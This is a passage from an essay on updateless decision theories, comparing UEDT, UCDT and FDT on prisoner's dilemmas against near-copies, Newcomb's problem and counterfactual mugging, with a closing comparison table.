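We can quantify steps 5 and 6 with Topper's payoffs, under which a player loses 3 by cooperating and gains 6 if the other player cooperates. Suppose each agent reproduces the ideal theory's recommendation 90% of the time, the errors are independent, and each agent thinks the ideal theory equally likely to recommend either act. Two agents then act alike with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. A UEDT agent expects 5.92 from cooperating and 5.08 from defecting, so she cooperates. At 80% accuracy the figures are reversed and she defects; the break-even point is about 85%. A UCDT agent defects at any accuracy, unless she thinks it more than 50% likely that the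 other agent runs exactly her function.

Kollin dismisses that last possibility because there are so many ways to approximate a theory that two agents would hardly ever choose the same one. Whether it can be dismissed depends on the stakes. With the million-dollar payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use for the twin dilemma, a UCDT agent should cooperate if the chance of an identical function is above 0.1%. Two instances of the same software might easily exceed that threshold, though two agents built by different people probably would not.

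Another objection the essay answers is that agents could run the ideal theory exactly for simple problems and approximate it only for hard ones. Kollin replies that they would then have to draw the line between simple and hard in the same place, since functions that differ in a single situation are different functions. This seems too strict. If both agents compute the same answer to the prisoner's dilemma in the same way, it is hard to see why a disagreement about some unrelated problem should matter. Pragmatic FDT avoids this difficulty by comparing two processes only on inputs that matter to the decision.

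Agents might also adopt a common convention for approximating. Kollin thinks this would help UEDT agents more, because any increase in similarity strengthens the correlation, whereas UCDT agents need the convention to be exact. An agent with a powerful computer would then have to waste much of its computing power to match a weaker one.

Lukas Finnveden suggested that each agent could imagine that she is the ideal reasoner, whose decision influences every approximation. This would seem to give two such agents a reason to cooperate. But an ideal reasoner who knew that her opponent was only imagining herself to be ideal would expect the opponent to cooperate anyway, and would exploit this by defecting. Both agents can reason this way, so both defect.

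The best reply seems to come from a commenter on the essay, who argues that an agent adds logical nodes to her model because they help her predict what happens when she decides. The history of her software doesn't determine where she must draw them, so she may use a single node for both players if it gives good predictions. That would let near-copies cooperate, but the agent would then be choosing her graph by how well her choices predict the other player's, which comes close to the correlations that a UEDT agent uses.

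UEDT agents face a separate difficulty. In Kollin's model, the two approximations are correlated only because nobody is sure what the ideal theory recommends. Suppose a UEDT agent works out for certain that the ideal theory recommends cooperation. Her own act then gives her no further evidence about the other player, who will cooperate with probability 90% whatever she does, so she gains 3 by defecting. Kollin explicitly assumes that nothing screens off the correlation in this way, but agents may well know what their theory recommends in a problem as famous as the prisoner's dilemma. Kollin also grants that agents who develop from different starting principles, instead of imitating a common ideal, may be too weakly correlated to cooperate even under UEDT.

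A UCDT agent may do better in Newcomb's problem than against a near-copy. If the predictor models this particular agent, including her mistakes, the prediction comes from her own function and she takes one box. Kollin also mentions Troll Bridge, a logical analogue of the smoking lesion in which people usually think that UCDT gives the right answer and UEDT the wrong one. Kollin therefore claims only that anyone who wants updateless agents to cooperate reliably with similar opponents has a reason to prefer UEDT, other things being equal.

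### Updating and counterfactuals as separate axes

UCDT differs from UEDT in its kind of counterfactual, and from the conditioning version of FDT in its treatment of observations. In the conversation with Open Philanthropy, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI proposed classifying theories by three such choices: whether the agent uses conditional probabilities or causal-style counterfactuals, whether she judges from her prior or from her updated beliefs, and whether she regards herself as a physical object or as an algorithm. These choices give eight combinations, and FDT and UCDT share one.

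A 2026 proposal also treats updating and the type of counterfactual as separate axes, and adds another for the rule used to score gambles. It divides updating more finely, distinguishing an updateless agent, who chooses a policy from a standpoint before the observation, from a resolute agent, who updates her beliefs but carries out an earlier plan. The two may act alike for different reasons. The scoring rule can matter as much as either of the other choices. Suppose the prize in counterfactual mugging is $250 instead of $10,000. An updateless agent who maximises expected dollars pays, because any prize above $100 is enough. A cautious updateless agent who gives an even chance of the better outcome a weight of only one quarter refuses, because she needs a prize above $300.

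Separating the axes helps to show which part of a theory produces each payoff. UCDT and UEDT agents do equally well in counterfactual mugging, so the $4,950 is not specifically due to logical counterfactuals. Theories that treat observations in the same way can still earn different payoffs in games with near-copies. The table's payoffs assume a 99% accurate predictor for the transparent boxes and a perfect one for counterfactual mugging.

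| Criterion | FDT, conditioning on the observation | FDT as printed, without conditioning | UCDT and the preferred FDT | UEDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of counterfactual | Logical | Logical | Logical | Conditional probability |
| Standpoint of evaluation | Updated beliefs | Prior | Prior | Prior |
| What the agent chooses | One act | One act | A policy | A policy |
| Transparent boxes, average | $11,000 | $990,010 | $990,010 | $990,010 |
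| Counterfactual mugging, average | $0 | $4,950 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Guard and inmate, average of the two roles | −0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Red and blue rooms | $10 only with the right expectations | $10 only with the right expectations | $10 | $10 |
| Would followers who foresaw these problems keep the theory? | No | No, because of the coloured rooms | Yes | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy | Defect, unless an identical function is likely enough | Defect, unless an identical function is likely enough | Defect, unless an identical function is likely enough | Cooperate, if the correlation is strong enough |
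| Needs a prior besides current beliefs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Needs an account of logical counterfactuals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but needs probabilities for its own outputs |
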